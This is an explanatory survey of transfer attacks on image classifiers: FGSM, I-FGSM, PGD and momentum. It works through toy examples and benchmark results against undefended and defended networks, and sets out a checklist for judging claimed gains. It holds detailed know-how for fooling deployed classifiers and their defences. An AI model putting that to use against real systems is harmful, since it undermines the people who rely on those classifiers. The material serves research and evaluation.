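# Strengthening transfer attacks on image classifiers: momentum, ensembles and surrogates trained on predicted labels, compared with the plain attack

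## The plain transfer attack

A transfer attack makes an image classifier, the *victim*, give a wrong answer without access to its inner workings. The attacker alters an image until a different classifier whose workings are open, the *surrogate*, gets it wrong, then submits the altered image to the victim. Papers also call the surrogate a substitute, proxy or source model. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, put the share of altered images that also fooled the victim in earlier studies at around 30 to 70 percent. Many refinements aim to raise that share, and the plain attack is the baseline for judging them.

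### Classifiers, gradients and the perturbation budget

An image classifier is a function *f*, here a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image, returns a probability for each class in a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest probability. Engineers train the network with a loss L(f(x), y), which is small when the network gives the true label *y* of image *x* a high probability and large otherwise. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. At each training step, backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

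An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient has one number for each colour channel of each pixel. The number's sign shows whether brightening or darkening the pixel in that channel would raise the loss, and its size shows how strongly a small change would affect it.

An *adversarial example* is a slightly altered image that the classifier gets wrong although it got the original right. Most work on transfer measures the alteration by the largest change to any single pixel, and the *perturbation budget* ε is the cap on that change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets every pixel become up to 16 levels lighter or darker. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified this kind of cap by the precision of the image format. They argued that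 a classifier's output should not depend on differences smaller than 1/255, because an 8-bit image discards them. A budget of 16/255 is sixteen times that threshold.

In an *untargeted* attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label, and so searches within the budget for the image with the highest loss on the true label. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label beforehand, such as "ambulance" for a picture of a dog.

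### What the attacker knows

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) divides the attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data, the input features (for images, the pixels), the learning algorithm with its loss, and the trained weights. An attacker who knows all four has *white-box* access and can compute the victim's gradients directly. This attack doesn't rely on transfer, and its result measures the victim's weakness in the worst case.

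An attacker without the victim's weights must train or download a surrogate. If the attacker has the victim's architecture and training data, they can train a surrogate that differs only in its random starting weights. Otherwise, they have to collect similar images and guess at an architecture, or use a public network trained for the same task.

Answers to queries are a separate resource. Many systems let anyone submit an image and get back a label, sometimes with probabilities. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, include queries in their definition of a *black-box* attack, whereas Demontis and colleagues exclude them, so the term alone doesn't show whether an attacker can query the victim. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) draws a more useful distinction, under which the attacker in a transfer attack proper sends the victim no queries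 while making the altered images. Other attackers use the victim's answers to guide the alteration or as labels for training a surrogate. Those who train a surrogate this way still compute every gradient on it, but a comparison with a zero-query attack has to count the queries they used to train it.

### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM. It computes one gradient, at the unaltered image, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

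$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the budget could raise it more. Real networks are not linear, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor estimate of the gradient once the pixels have changed by the full budget.

The iterative version, I-FGSM, answers this with many small steps and a fresh gradient at each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, call it the basic iterative method. Starting from x₀ = x, the attacker repeats

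$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and the clipping pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value.

*Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, uses the same update but starts from a random point inside the budget. A different start can help the search avoid a poor local optimum. The names are not always used strictly. *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning* (2019), for example, uses the name PGD for the I-FGSM update with no random start. The *plain transfer attack* runs I-FGSM or PGD on one ready-made surrogate and passes the result to the victim unchanged.

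### One step on three pixels

A toy example shows why the attack works and why it can transfer to another model. Take an image of three pixels with values between 0 and 1, x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), and a surrogate that computes a score as a weighted sum, with weights (3, −2, 1) and a bias of −0.9. A positive score means "cat", which is the true label, and a negative score means "dog". The score is 1.8 − 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.3, so the surrogate classifies the image correctly. Applying a logistic function to the score gives a probability of 0.57 for "cat", and the loss is 0.55.

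To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the score. The gradient of the loss therefore points in the opposite direction to the weights, and its signs are (−, +, −). With a budget of 0.1, FGSM produces x′ = (0.5, 0.6, 0.3). The new score is 1.5 − 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.3, so the surrogate classifies x′ as "dog". The score has dropped by 0.6, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 6).

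Ten steps of I-FGSM at a step size of 0.01 would end at the same image, because the gradient of a linear classifier has the same signs everywhere. Any difference between the two attacks must come from the nonlinearity of a real network.

Now submit x′ to three victims that the attacker has never seen.

| Classifier | Weights | Bias | Score before | Score after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
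| Surrogate | (3, −2, 1) | −0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 | dog (wrong) |
| Victim A | (2, −3, −1) | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | dog (wrong) |
| Victim B | (2, −3, −1) | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | cat (right) |
| Victim C | (1, 3, 1) | −2.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | cat (right) |

Victim A's weights differ from the surrogate's, and its third weight has the opposite sign. The change to the third pixel therefore raises A's score, but the changes to the other two pixels lower it by more, so the attack transfers. Victim B has the same weights as A but a larger margin. The perturbation lowers its score, but not enough to change the prediction; a budget above 0.15 would succeed. Victim C's large second weight has the opposite sign from the surrogate's, so C gives the altered image a slightly higher cat score than the original, and a bigger budget would only raise the score further. Goodfellow and colleagues state in general form that the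 perturbation needs a positive dot product with the gradient of the victim's loss and that the budget needs to be large enough.

An attack that could change only three pixels would have to change them visibly. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the effects of small changes to each of them add up. If the average absolute weight of a linear classifier on such an image were only 0.001, a budget of 16/255 per value would let an attack shift its score by about 9.4.

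### Why altered images carry over

It follows from arithmetic that the perturbation helps against a victim whose weights are similar to the surrogate's. There are only hypotheses about why separately trained networks should be similar in the relevant way.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks behave almost linearly and that training on the same task leads them to roughly the same weights. They made FGSM examples on a network trained to read handwritten digits and gave them to two simpler classifiers. When both models erred, a linear classifier (softmax regression) gave the same wrong digit as the original network 84.6% of the time, against 54.3% for a markedly non-linear one. This fits the hypothesis for digits. But Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that the explanation based on weights did not hold on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, as Klause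 and Bunzel note in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025). *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of linearity, in which networks were *more* non-linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This is stronger evidence against strict linearity than against the looser idea that gradients agree, because many small bends can still leave the overall slope pointing the same way.

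Demontis and colleagues developed that looser idea. For a small perturbation δ, the victim's loss rises by approximately the dot product of δ with the victim's gradient, so transfer should depend on the size of the victim's gradients and how closely the surrogate's gradients align with them. A third factor is the variance of the surrogate's loss, because an erratic loss surface leads the search into optima that other models lack. They confirmed the pattern on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, mostly with models far smaller than current image networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) is consistent with this. It compares maps of the input regions to which each classifier is sensitive. The maps had almost no similarity when one or both classifiers had ordinary training. Among adversarially trained classifiers (networks trained on attacked images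 to resist them), the similarity was consistently positive. Transfer rates followed the same division.

Another hypothesis attributes transfer to the data. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), images contain "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can destroy or reverse. Different networks trained on similar images learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that flips one of them for one network flips it for others. To test this, several architectures were trained on images in which only the non-robust features were useful. Adversarial examples from the original model transferred more often to the architectures that became more accurate on these images. This hypothesis is compatible with aligned gradients, and shared non-robust features could be the reason the gradients align.

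An older explanation for transfer is that the two models have similar decision boundaries, the surfaces in pixel space where a classifier's answer changes. Katzir and Elovici collect two objections from the literature. Similarity is symmetric, yet swapping the surrogate and the victim changes the transfer rate. Similar boundaries should also yield the same wrong label on both models, yet targeted and untargeted transfer occur at different rates. They argue instead that an example transfers if one of the victim's boundaries lies between the original image and the altered one. This is close to a definition of an error, but they based an experiment on it. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digit images and tried them on 100 networks that differed from the surrogate only in their random starting weights. The chance of transfer varied little among examples from the same image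 (a standard deviation of 0.02) and much more over the whole set (0.18). Some images are easier to attack, so a success rate depends on which images a study uses. They also conclude that an attacker cannot practically predict whether a given example will transfer. However, their examples were just across the surrogate's boundary. FGSM and I-FGSM push the loss as high as the budget allows, and Demontis and colleagues describe such high-confidence examples as better at transferring.

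### A benchmark and its puzzle

Studies of transfer have used different images, surrogates and budgets, so their success rates are hard to compare. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reran many published attacks under one set of conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images with known labels, resized to 224 × 224 pixels. The surrogate was ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, unless an attack required another. The budget was 16/255, and untargeted attacks ran for 10 steps of 1.6/255.

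Eight of the thirteen models in the test are standard networks. Four are convolutional (ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four are vision transformers, a newer design that splits the image into patches and relates them to one another (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The other five are defences. One is an adversarially trained network (AT). Two use a trained network to clean the image before classifying it (HGD and NRP), and another cleans it with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators (DiffPure). The last adds random noise to the image to smooth out the classifier's answers (RS). The success rate is the percentage of altered images that the model mislabels.

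For the two simplest attacks, Wang and colleagues obtained these rates:

| Model under attack | FGSM (1 step) | I-FGSM (10 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 49.2 | 99.6 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 |
| PiT | 14.1 | 11.7 |
| Visformer | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 |
| AT | 40.0 | 39.7 |
| HGD | 8.8 | 5.9 |
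| RS | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| NRP | 53.1 | 42.3 |
| DiffPure | 15.8 | 8.7 |

I-FGSM fools its surrogate, ResNet-50, almost every time, while FGSM fools it only half the time. FGSM does better on all twelve other models, by 18 points on VGG-16 but by only a fraction of a point on AT and RS. It even fools VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50. The published averages over all thirteen models, 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM, understate FGSM's lead on the other models because they include I-FGSM's near-perfect score on the surrogate. Without ResNet-50, the averages are 28.7% for FGSM and 21.7% for I-FGSM.

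Kurakin and colleagues had already seen the effect in 2016, though its size depended on how they counted. They transferred examples between two copies of Inception-v3 that differed in their random initialisation and order of training, with a budget of 16 levels. Among examples that had fooled the surrogate, 56% of the FGSM images transferred, against 46% of the I-FGSM images. Among all images, the rates were 52% and 51%. FGSM fooled its own network on 65% of the images and I-FGSM on 78%, so excluding the failures probably left FGSM with an easier set. The benchmark does no such filtering and still finds a wide gap on VGG-16, so filtering cannot fully explain the effect.

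### Overfitting to the surrogate

The usual explanation is overfitting. An attack overfits when it exploits quirks of the surrogate that other models do not share, much as a model overfits when it learns quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. I-FGSM recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it follows the surrogate's loss in detail. Some of that detail reflects what any network trained on the task would learn, but some comes from the surrogate's own architecture and random initialization, and following it raises the loss only on the surrogate. FGSM takes a single step, so it cannot follow this detail. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) cites evidence that some perturbations fail to transfer because they end up on sharp peaks of the loss that exist only for the surrogate.

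Kurakin and colleagues suggested overfitting as a possible explanation but did not test it. Another of their results supports it. An iterative attack that pushed images towards the class the surrogate gave the lowest probability fooled that surrogate in over 99% of cases but transferred worst of all, at 13% between the two copies of Inception-v3 on the filtered count. Wang and colleagues also attribute their results to overfitting, and say that momentum, a running sum of past gradients, reduces it.

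A simpler mechanism may explain part of the gap. FGSM moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the whole budget. In the benchmark's version of I-FGSM, the ten steps add up to exactly 16/255, so a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If the sign is reversed on three of the ten steps, the pixel ends up 6.4/255 from where it began. I-FGSM images are therefore probably perturbed less than FGSM images under the same nominal budget, and Kurakin and colleagues found that transfer rises with the size of the perturbation. Their own I-FGSM took 20 steps of one level each within a budget of 16, so a pixel could make up for a few reversals, and the two attacks transferred almost equally well in their unfiltered count. The benchmark does not separate this effect from overfitting.

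Papers differ on which attacks transfer poorly. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) repeats the older view that iterative methods are stronger on their own model but transfer less well, while *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes both FGSM and PGD as prone to overfitting the surrogate. "The baseline" in a paper on transfer can therefore mean either a single-step or an iterative attack, and the choice affects how large an improvement appears. A refinement that reached 60% on VGG-16 in the benchmark would be 23.5 points above I-FGSM but 5.4 points above FGSM, which needs one gradient per image instead of ten.

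## What a fair comparison with the plain attack requires

The plain attack's measured success rate also varies between studies. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM images made on ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 17.7% of the time. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured 43.6% for PGD with the same pair of architectures and the same perturbation budget. PGD's random start is unlikely to explain the gap, because *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found the two attacks about equally good, with PGD usually slightly behind. The images differed, and probably the number of steps and the network weights did too. The gain credited to a refinement therefore depends on these details as well as the choice of baseline.

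In *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) chose I-FGSM as the common baseline for ten attacks because it contains nothing designed to help transfer. They take better transfer than I-FGSM as a sign of a better attack. That inference is valid only if everything else in the two runs is equal, which is often not the case in published comparisons.

### Two re-evaluations

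Two groups reran many published attacks under common conditions.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Li and colleagues (TA-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 23 | more than 30 |
| Surrogate | ResNet-50 in the main test | each of ten networks in turn |
| Undefended victims | three convolutional networks, one transformer | the other nine networks, then 15 more |
| Defences | nine | none in the main test |
| Images | 5,000 from ImageNet | 5,000 from ImageNet |
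| Budget | 16/255 | 8/255 |
| Steps | 10 for momentum attacks, 50 for other iterative attacks | 100 |
| Score | share of altered images the victim gets wrong | share the victim still gets right |

Zhao and colleagues sorted the attacks into five categories by how they work, and ran each attack with only its core idea, without the other refinements its inventors had added. Their nine defences are three that process the image before classification, three that purify it with a network, and three adversarially trained classifiers.

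The ten networks in TA-Bench are five convolutional networks, from VGG-19 to the recent ConvNeXt, four vision transformers, and one network built from simpler fully connected layers. Li and colleagues report the accuracy the victims retain, so a lower number means a stronger attack. I-FGSM left accuracy at 91.58%, averaged over every pairing of surrogate and victim. All ten networks had classified the original images correctly, so the plain attack fooled a victim about one time in twelve.

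### Testing "A plus B" against B

Suppose a researcher combines a new attack, A, with an existing attack, B, and compares the result with B alone. This comparison shows whether A adds something to B, but not whether A is better than B or whether B would have improved as much with the same extra computation.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of Admix, which blends a little of another picture into the image before computing the gradient. The original paper compared Admix plus SI with SI alone. SI averages gradients over copies of the image with scaled pixel values. When Zhao and colleagues ran each method alone with five copies per step, SI fooled Inception-v3 on 61.8% of images and Admix on 53.4%. They found that the original papers for 13 of the 23 attacks did not directly compare the attack with another in the same category. A few of those 13 were the first of their kind, so there was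 no earlier attack in the category to compare them with.

Testing each idea alone also has a drawback, because a real attacker can combine them. Li and colleagues searched for the strongest combination of simple refinements and used it as a second baseline. This combination adds random noise to the image, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image at random, and uses a form of momentum. It cut average accuracy from 91.58% to 42.42% while computing one gradient per step, as the plain attack does, so a difference in computation cannot explain this large gain.

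Several published improvements disappeared against this stronger baseline. NAA, which disrupts the surrogate's internal features instead of its final answer, reduced average accuracy by 19 points when Li and colleagues added it to I-FGSM. When added to the combination, it left accuracy at 42.60%, marginally worse for the attacker than the combination alone. Some attacks still helped. SGM, for example, which lets more of the gradient flow through skip connections, lowered accuracy from 35.70% to 31.97% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. An attack can therefore improve greatly on the plain attack without helping someone who already applies simpler refinements.

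### Unequal numbers of gradients

Computing gradients takes up most of an attack's running time. The number of gradients computed per image is the number of steps times the gradients per step times the number of surrogates. Averaging gradients from several altered copies of the image smooths out some of the surrogate's quirks, which gives an attack an advantage over one that uses a single gradient, regardless of their other differences.

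Zhao and colleagues found this imbalance in comparisons between newer and older attacks. Admix, SI and VT (variance tuning) use several copies by default, and the papers that introduced them compared them directly with DI (random resizing and padding) and TI (shifting), which used only one copy. At every step, VT corrects the gradient using the gradients at 20 random nearby points.

Li and colleagues built controls for three attacks, VT, IR and TAIG. Each control altered the image in the same way as the original attack and computed the same number of gradients per step, but left out the mechanism that the attack's inventors had credited. All three controls reduced average victim accuracy more than the original attacks did. Averaging the gradients therefore probably accounts for most of what these attacks gain over the plain one.

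A critique of unfair comparisons can have the same fault. Wang and colleagues note that some later attacks fail to beat VMI-FGSM, which combines variance tuning with momentum. VMI-FGSM averages 52.7% in their benchmark, against 39.9% for AdaMSI-FGM and 36.3% for AI-FGTM. But these two attacks adjust the step size and the momentum, and appear to compute only one gradient per step. MI-FGSM, which is I-FGSM with momentum, is a closer match because it also needs one gradient per step. It averages 38.3%, which is 1.6 points below AdaMSI-FGM and 2.0 points above AI-FGTM. Neither of the two later attacks is much of an advance, but most of their deficit against VMI-FGSM probably comes from the extra gradients it computes.

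### Equal steps, different peaks

Giving every attack the same number of steps can make a comparison unfair, because success against a victim can level off early for one attack and late for another, and for some it falls after the peak. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, momentum attacks peaked within ten steps, while the other iterative attacks ran for 50 to make sure that they had converged. Untargeted tests usually use ten steps, which is enough for momentum attacks but may be too few for the others.

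Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey and critique of black-box attacks, show how much the cut-off can matter. When they ran targeted attacks for longer than the usual 40 steps, the success rate of MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing, rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. They also compared it with SMI-FGSM, whose steps take almost twice as long. SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead after 100 steps, but MIDI-FGSM was ahead when both had 30 minutes per batch of images.

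They conclude that researchers should run attacks until success levels off and equalise running time instead of steps. Running time depends on hardware and code, as they acknowledge, so a count of gradients is easier to reproduce. Either measure shows a drawback in Zhao and colleagues' design, which compares attacks evenly within a category but not between categories. Their resizing attack used 50 steps with five copies each, or 250 gradients per image, while their momentum attack used ten.

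An attacker who cannot query the victim cannot tell at which step success peaks. Suya and colleagues found that attacks fooled the surrogates on every image almost at once, long before success on the victim stopped rising. The surrogate's loss was no better as a guide, since it kept climbing after success against an adversarially trained Inception-v3 had peaked at about ten steps. Reporting each attack at its best step on the test victims therefore assumes knowledge the attacker would not have. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by tuning the attacks on 500 separate images and then checking their conclusions on 15 networks not used in the tuning.

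### Large budgets and old victims

A test cannot rank attacks when every attack fools nearly every victim. Suya and colleagues report that almost all attacks approach 100% success on undefended networks if the perturbation budget is large enough. When they halved the budget to 8/255, success rates on Inception-v3 fell below 60% for some attacks. Against an adversarially trained victim, the best and worst attacks were about 30 percentage points apart.

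Testing only on old victims can make attacks look more alike than they are, even at a small budget. TA-Bench includes GAPF, an attack that trains a separate network to produce perturbations. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, GAPF cut the average accuracy of ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3 to 9.3%, and the combination of simple refinements cut it to 6.8%, a gap of 2.5 points. Over all ten victims, the gap was almost 22 points (52.9% for GAPF against 31.1% for the combination), partly because GAPF left two of the transformers with an accuracy of about 86%.

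Zhao and colleagues judged GAPF much more favourably. It fooled their three convolutional victims over 99% of the time and the transformer 72.5% of the time, and they concluded that attacks which build new models usually beat those that use ready-made surrogates. The two results are compatible because Zhao and colleagues used twice the budget, tested mostly older convolutional networks as undefended victims, and compared GAPF with single refinements instead of a combination.

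Victims with the same name can also differ in robustness. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, a widely used library of image models, now offers ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, and that these networks are more robust. They recommend testing on the newer weights.

Attacks with equal budgets can also change the image by different amounts, as the comparison of FGSM with I-FGSM suggested. Zhao and colleagues measured overall distortion with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where a lower value means more distortion. PGD scored 28.1 and momentum 24.9, so momentum's mean squared change was about twice as large. Some of the gain from momentum might therefore come from larger changes. Random resizing scored 28.0, so larger changes cannot explain its higher success rate.

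### Resizing, cropping and saving

A deployed classifier usually preprocesses its images. The standard procedure for ResNet-50 resizes the image to 256 × 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which can weaken a finely tuned perturbation, and cropping removes any changes the attacker made near the edges. Li and colleagues found that earlier studies often skipped preprocessing or only resized the image to fit the victim's input.

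They measured the effect with I-FGSM images made on ResNet-50 at a budget of 8/255. The victims' average accuracy was 86.16% without the usual preprocessing and 87.79% with it, so preprocessing removed about 12% of the errors. Other surrogates and attacks gave similar results. Leaving out the preprocessing inflates the scores of both attacks in a comparison, so it distorts the measured gain only if one attack's perturbations survive resizing better than the other's. That is plausible for attacks that resize the image while computing gradients.

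File formats raise a similar problem. An attack computes fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores only whole numbers. Wang and colleagues found several studies that had submitted the unrounded values to the victim. They recommend saving each image as a PNG or JPEG first. PNG only rounds the values, while JPEG compression also discards fine detail.

### Errors that the attack did not transfer

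Including the surrogates in an average, as Wang and colleagues do, inflates an attack's score more when the attack uses more surrogates. If an attack fools every surrogate 100% of the time and any held-out victim (a network that was not a surrogate) 40% of the time, its average over a benchmark of thirteen networks is 44.6% with one surrogate and 58.5% with four, even though transfer has not improved. For the basic four-network ensemble in the benchmark, excluding the surrogates lowers the average from 66.8% to 52.2%. TA-Bench avoids the problem by leaving the surrogate out of each average.

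Images that the victim gets wrong without any attack also inflate success rates. Zhao and colleagues selected images that their four undefended convolutional networks classified correctly, but the defended classifiers still got some of them wrong. One adversarially trained network misclassified 22.2% of the unaltered images. PGD's "success rate" against it was 22.1%, so the plain attack had no measurable effect. For another adversarially trained network, the error rate on unaltered images and PGD's success rate were both 18.6%.

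If a victim's error rate is *e* on the original images and *s* on the altered ones, a rough correction is

$$\frac{s-e}{1-e}$$

The corrected success rate estimates the share of correctly classified images that the attack turned into errors, assuming that images misclassified before the attack stay misclassified. A third adversarially trained network had an error rate of 56.8% on the originals and 61.2% under PGD, so its corrected success rate is about 10%.

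The same problem probably affects the adversarially trained network in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Every gradient-based attack scores between 39.7% and 49.7% against it, with I-FGSM the lowest. This narrow range suggests that the network misclassifies a little under 40% of the images without any attack.

### Equal knowledge

Two attacks may also rest on different assumptions about what the attacker has. Suya and colleagues classified 164 black-box attacks by query access, by how much detail the victim's answers contain, by how far the attacker's data overlap with the victim's training data, and by whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. An attacker who downloads a surrogate counts as knowing the data it was trained on. Both re-evaluations use surrogates and victims trained on the same ImageNet data, so even their tests of the plain attack assume a well-informed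 attacker. Suya and colleagues cite evidence that attacks succeed considerably less often when the overlap is low.

Suya and colleagues also show that a baseline can outperform a new attack when it gets the same resources. ODS-RGF uses four surrogates to guide its queries to the victim. In its original evaluation, it needed 1,242 queries on average, against 2,317 for the Square Attack, which searches by queries alone. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They first tried a transfer attack, then ran the Square Attack only on the images that had failed to transfer. The average fell to 117 queries, with success on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%.

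When a surrogate is trained on the victim's answers, the plain attack in the comparison should also be allowed to query the victim, to choose the best of several ready-made surrogates. An attacker who can make thousands of queries for training could instead use a few of them to make this choice.

### How to check a claimed gain

1. Remove the surrogates from the average. For each victim, find the error rate on unaltered images and apply the correction above, unless the study had already excluded those images.
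2. Multiply steps by gradients per step and by surrogates, for both attacks. If the totals differ, look for a control that spends the same total without the new mechanism. Count queries and training separately.
3. Look for a curve of success against steps, and check that the researchers chose the stopping point on victims outside the final test.
4. Find the result for the new attack alone against its closest rival alone, and then its result on top of a strong combination of older refinements.
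5. Look for results at 8/255 or below, on a transformer and on an adversarially trained network. Disregard any ranking in which all the rates are close to 100%.
6. Check that the researchers saved the images as files and applied each victim's usual resizing and cropping.
7. List what the new attack's user has and the plain attack's user lacks, such as more surrogates, better data or access to the victim's answers. Then look for a baseline that uses the same things.

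## Momentum: summing gradients over steps

I-FGSM bases each step on the newest gradient alone, so a pixel moves forward and then back if the sign of the surrogate's gradient there flips between steps. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) replaced the newest gradient with a running sum of all the gradients so far, and called the attack the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). The idea comes from optimisation, where momentum carries a search through narrow valleys and over small humps. MI-FGSM still needs only one gradient per step and stores only one extra array.

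### The update

The attacker chooses a number of steps T and sets the step size α to ε/T. The running sum g starts at zero. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the current image.
2. Divide it by its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
3. Multiply the old running sum by a decay factor μ and add the normalised gradient.
4. Move every pixel by α in the direction given by the sign of the new sum, then clip any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value.

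$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(f(x_t), y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

With α = ε/T, no pixel can change by more than ε over the T steps, so the clipping matters only for larger step sizes. A decay factor of 0 reduces the attack to I-FGSM, and a factor of 1 gives all past gradients equal weight.

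I-FGSM doesn't need the division in part 2 because the sign function discards the gradient's size, but a sum of gradients depends on their sizes. Dong and colleagues noticed that the gradient's size varies from step to step, which is likely with cross-entropy. The derivative of the loss with respect to the true class's score has an absolute value of one minus that class's probability. If the surrogate gives the true class a probability of 99% at the start and 1% a few steps later, this factor grows from 0.01 to 0.99. Without the division, the late gradients would far outweigh the early ones in the sum.

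### Two pixels, three steps

Suppose an image has two pixels, the decay factor is 1, and the normalised gradients over three steps are (0.6, 0.4), (0.7, −0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). For simplicity, the gradients are the same for both attacks, although in practice the two attacks' images would differ after the second step.

| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM moves | Running sum | MI-FGSM moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
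| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+, +) | (0.6, 0.4) | (+, +) |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | (+, −) | (1.3, 0.1) | (+, +) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+, +) | (1.9, 0.5) | (+, +) |

Both attacks move the first pixel by three steps. I-FGSM moves the second pixel by one net step and MI-FGSM moves it by three, because the single negative gradient is too small to turn the sum negative. The decay factor determines how large a negative gradient must be to do that. With any factor below 0.75, the sum for the second pixel would turn negative at step 2, and MI-FGSM would make the same moves as I-FGSM.

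With the same total budget, FGSM would use only the first gradient and would also move both pixels by three steps. FGSM and MI-FGSM differ when a pixel's later gradients outweigh the first and have the opposite sign, as in 0.1, −0.3, −0.3. FGSM moves that pixel up by the full budget, while MI-FGSM moves it up one step and then down two.

### The 2017 experiments

Dong and colleagues tested seven ImageNet networks. Four had ordinary training (Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152), and each served in turn as the surrogate. The other three had *ensemble adversarial training*, which adds images attacked through other networks to the training data. All seven networks classified the 1,000 original images correctly, so the success rates include no errors from before the attack. The budget was 16/255, the decay factor was 1, and both iterative attacks ran for ten steps.

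With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled Inception-v4 on 48.8% of images, compared with 22.8% for I-FGSM and 28.2% for FGSM. MI-FGSM and I-FGSM both fooled the surrogate itself on every image, while FGSM fooled it on 72.3%. Over the twelve pairings of a surrogate with a different undefended victim, the average success rates were 52.4% for MI-FGSM, 24.2% for I-FGSM and 28.6% for FGSM, so adding momentum to I-FGSM more than doubled its success. Momentum also more than doubled the success rate against the three adversarially trained victims, but only from 7.0% to 17.0%.

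Three of the four undefended networks belong to the Inception family, which increased MI-FGSM's average lead over FGSM. MI-FGSM beat FGSM by an average of 29 points when the surrogate and victim were both from that family, and by 18 points when one of them was ResNet-152.

Dong and colleagues then varied the settings, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. As they raised the decay factor from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, success against each victim rose to a peak near 1 and then fell. They also ran the attacks at budgets from 1/255 to 40/255, with a step size of one brightness level, so a larger budget also meant more steps. Success on ResNet-152 grew roughly in proportion to the budget for all three attacks, and fastest for MI-FGSM. Adding momentum therefore lets an attacker reach a given success rate with a smaller budget.

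### A smaller lead in the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses the same budget and number of steps as the main 2017 experiments. The averages below leave out its surrogate, ResNet-50.

| Victims | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended networks in the 2017 experiments (12 pairings) | 28.6 | 24.2 | 52.4 |
| Three convolutional networks, 2026 | 45.2 | 29.3 | 49.6 |
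| Four vision transformers, 2026 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 22.8 |

On the four transformers, momentum gains 10.5 points over I-FGSM and 6.8 over FGSM. The choice of baseline matters far more on the three convolutional networks, where momentum gains 20.3 points over I-FGSM and only 4.4 over FGSM. Results also vary between the defences that clean the image first. MI-FGSM fools HGD on 17.9% of images, about twice FGSM's 8.8%, but it fools DiffPure on only 13.3%, compared with 15.8% for FGSM.

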